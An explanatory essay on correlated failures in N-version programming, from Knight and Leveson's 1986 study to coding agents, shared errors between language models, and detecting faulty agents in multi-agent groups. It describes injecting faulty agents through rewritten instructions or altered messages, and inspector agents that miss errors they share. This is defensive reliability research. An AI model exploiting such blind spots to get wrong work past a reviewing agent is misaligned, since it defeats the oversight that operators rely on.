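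N-version programming is meant to avoid common-mode faults in software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Its benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1984 experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

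For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had checked extensively. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

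If program i fails with probability p_i and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i · Π(1 − p_j),

where the last product covers every program except i. The first two terms give the chance of at least one failure, and the sum removes the cases with exactly one. For these programs, the formula predicts about 126 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

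Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average suggests. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together about 0.3 times.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which had been corrected during earlier use.

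Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson replied that critics had misdescribed it. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it doesn't work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that testing cannot establish independence when the required reliability is very high. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts one shared failure in 10 billion, and checking that prediction would take at least billions of runs.

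### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI systems that write and test code. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would have been expected in a million tests, but there were 429. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

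Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, which failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program.

The worst groups still failed 419 times. The figures would fit if about 18 programs shared one mistake. A random group of three has about a 31 per cent chance of including at least two of those programs, in which case voting cannot correct the mistake. That percentage of 419 is close to the observed average of 131.

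Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieves. They used 12 models and 224 programming problems, and calculated

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single),

where each R is the share of problems solved correctly: by the vote, by an average single program, and by a vote if failures were independent. Five programs together raised the share from 0.88 to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44, so independence would have given roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from the same model, effectiveness fell below 0.3. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

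### Correlated errors between language models

Language models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This measure leaves out questions that both models answer correctly, which would make any two good models look alike.

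In one set of results, covering 71 models, pairs of models chose the same option on 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In another, covering 349 models, pairs agreed on 42 per cent of such questions, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent.

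Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A group built from the best available models may therefore be less diverse than an operator would expect from models made by different companies. The study is from 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

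In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote count alone doesn't show which one.

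The loss of benefit is easy to calculate for numerical forecasts. If N forecasters have errors of the same typical size σ, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average forecast has an error variance of

σ² · [r + (1 − r)/N].

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Averaging the forecasts of three models with that correlation reduces the typical error by about 8 per cent. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, and averaging three people's forecasts at a correlation of 0.2 reduces the typical error by about 32 per cent.

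*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 tested models answered wrongly. On some, every model chose the same wrong option, while on others their choices were nearly as scattered as random guesses. Disagreement between models can therefore warn an operator about some of these errors, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Dropping one model from a pool of seven

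A pool of models tolerates a missing member better than a shared error. *Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) combined seven language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. For each question, a router picks three of them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the primary model and writes the answer. At eight points in its layers, the primary model also draws on the internal activity of all three. Only the router and these connections need training, so the original models stay unchanged.

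The researchers removed each of the seven in turn without any retraining. The average score on five tests fell from 60.53 to between 59.08 and 59.96. The paper's text gives the average change as −0.57 points, but that is the smallest of the seven losses in its detailed results, which average 1.01 points. Even the lowest score was well above the best single model's 54.56.

This shows that the pool can do without any one member, partly because the router can choose another, but not that it can tolerate a faulty member that stays connected. Such a model would still feed its activity to the primary model, or write the answer itself if the router chose it. Fein-Ashley and colleagues also tested ordinary voting among the seven models, which scored 54.37, slightly below the best model alone.

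### Detecting a faulty agent from its messages

Language-model agents carry out tasks in steps, often using tools and sending each other messages. In a group, one agent can build on another's mistake. Agents usually see only each other's messages, so they have to detect a fault from what a message contains or from a message failing to arrive.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into messages between agents working on 100 tasks, including web browsing, programming and office work. They called a failure silent if the group carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and later failed. Among failures with complete records, none was silent when a message carrying evidence was lost or late, compared with 76.2 per cent when part of the message's content was missing and 26.3 per cent when its content was wrong.

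In one example, the agent responsible for checking a message accepted it even though three required pieces of evidence were missing. A program could catch this by checking that every required field is present, but it would miss a wrong number in a complete message, just as a test for dead chips would miss a chip that silently miscalculates.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried using language models to detect wrong content in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). They made one agent in each group faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. One defence, the Inspector, is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. The other, the Challenger, instructs every agent to question what it receives. Together, the two defences recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable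 systems.

An inspector can only correct mistakes that it recognises. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model marks another's answers, it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Huang and colleagues inserted errors into particular agents, so the inspector was unlikely to share them. A fault that the whole group learned in training would be much harder for the inspector to detect.

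### Outvoting an agent or cutting it off

Outvoting a faulty agent leaves it connected to the others. Suppose five agents discuss a question and two of them are faulty. The healthy agents win the vote three to two, unless the faulty ones persuade one of them during the discussion, in which case the faulty agents win three to two. The agents can reduce this risk by voting before they read each other's answers, but then they lose the benefit of discussion.

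Cutting the two faulty agents' links stops them from influencing the three healthy ones, but the operator must first identify them. If the operator disconnects two healthy agents by mistake, the two faulty ones outvote the remaining healthy one. When agents have different roles, disconnecting one also removes its work, and the group needs another agent or source of information to replace it. Neither approach helps if all five agents have the same fault.

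The effect of losing an agent or its messages depends on how the group is organised. Both studies used the terms "flat" and "hierarchical", but they meant different things:

| Study and structure | What reaches the final decision | Result with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, linear | Work passed one way along a chain | Performance falls 23.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, flat | Work from agents that all exchange messages | Performance falls 10.5% |
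| Huang and colleagues, hierarchical | Several versions of the answer, seen by a higher-level agent | Performance falls 5.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, sequential | One worker's evidence, passed along a chain | 3.3% of tasks succeed |
| Zhou and colleagues, hierarchical | One worker's evidence, sent to a supervisor | 3.2% of tasks succeed |
| Zhou and colleagues, flat | The same evidence by two routes | 53.0% of tasks succeed |

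The hierarchical groups did best in one study, where the higher-level agent could compare several answers, and worst in the other, where the supervisor depended on a single worker. The results seem to depend on whether the final agent has a second source, though the studies also differed in their models, tasks and faults. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are much older than the models in the other study.

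Zhou and colleagues also scored many tasks strictly, counting them as successful only if the right evidence supported the answer. In the example with missing evidence, the task counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. A user who only wanted an answer would therefore see a higher success rate than the very low ones reported.

Switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of the tasks that failed in the study's baseline, while switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The second route helped most when a message carrying finished evidence disappeared, raising the success rate by about 66 percentage points over the other two structures. When the message arrived with wrong content, the gain was about 42 points.

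The flat structure made almost no difference when the original request to the worker was lost, because the work hadn't been done and there was no evidence to send by either route. Agents sometimes recovered from a lost message by looking again. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, a message with information from the website was lost on its way back to the group. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and succeeded in 74 of those 82. All 28 runs without another table failed.

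The two routes in the flat structure carry evidence from the same worker. They protect the group if one message is lost or altered on the way, but not if the worker makes a mistake, because both routes then carry the mistake. Zhou and colleagues added a mechanism to recover damaged evidence, but it also worked only while at least one route was unaffected.
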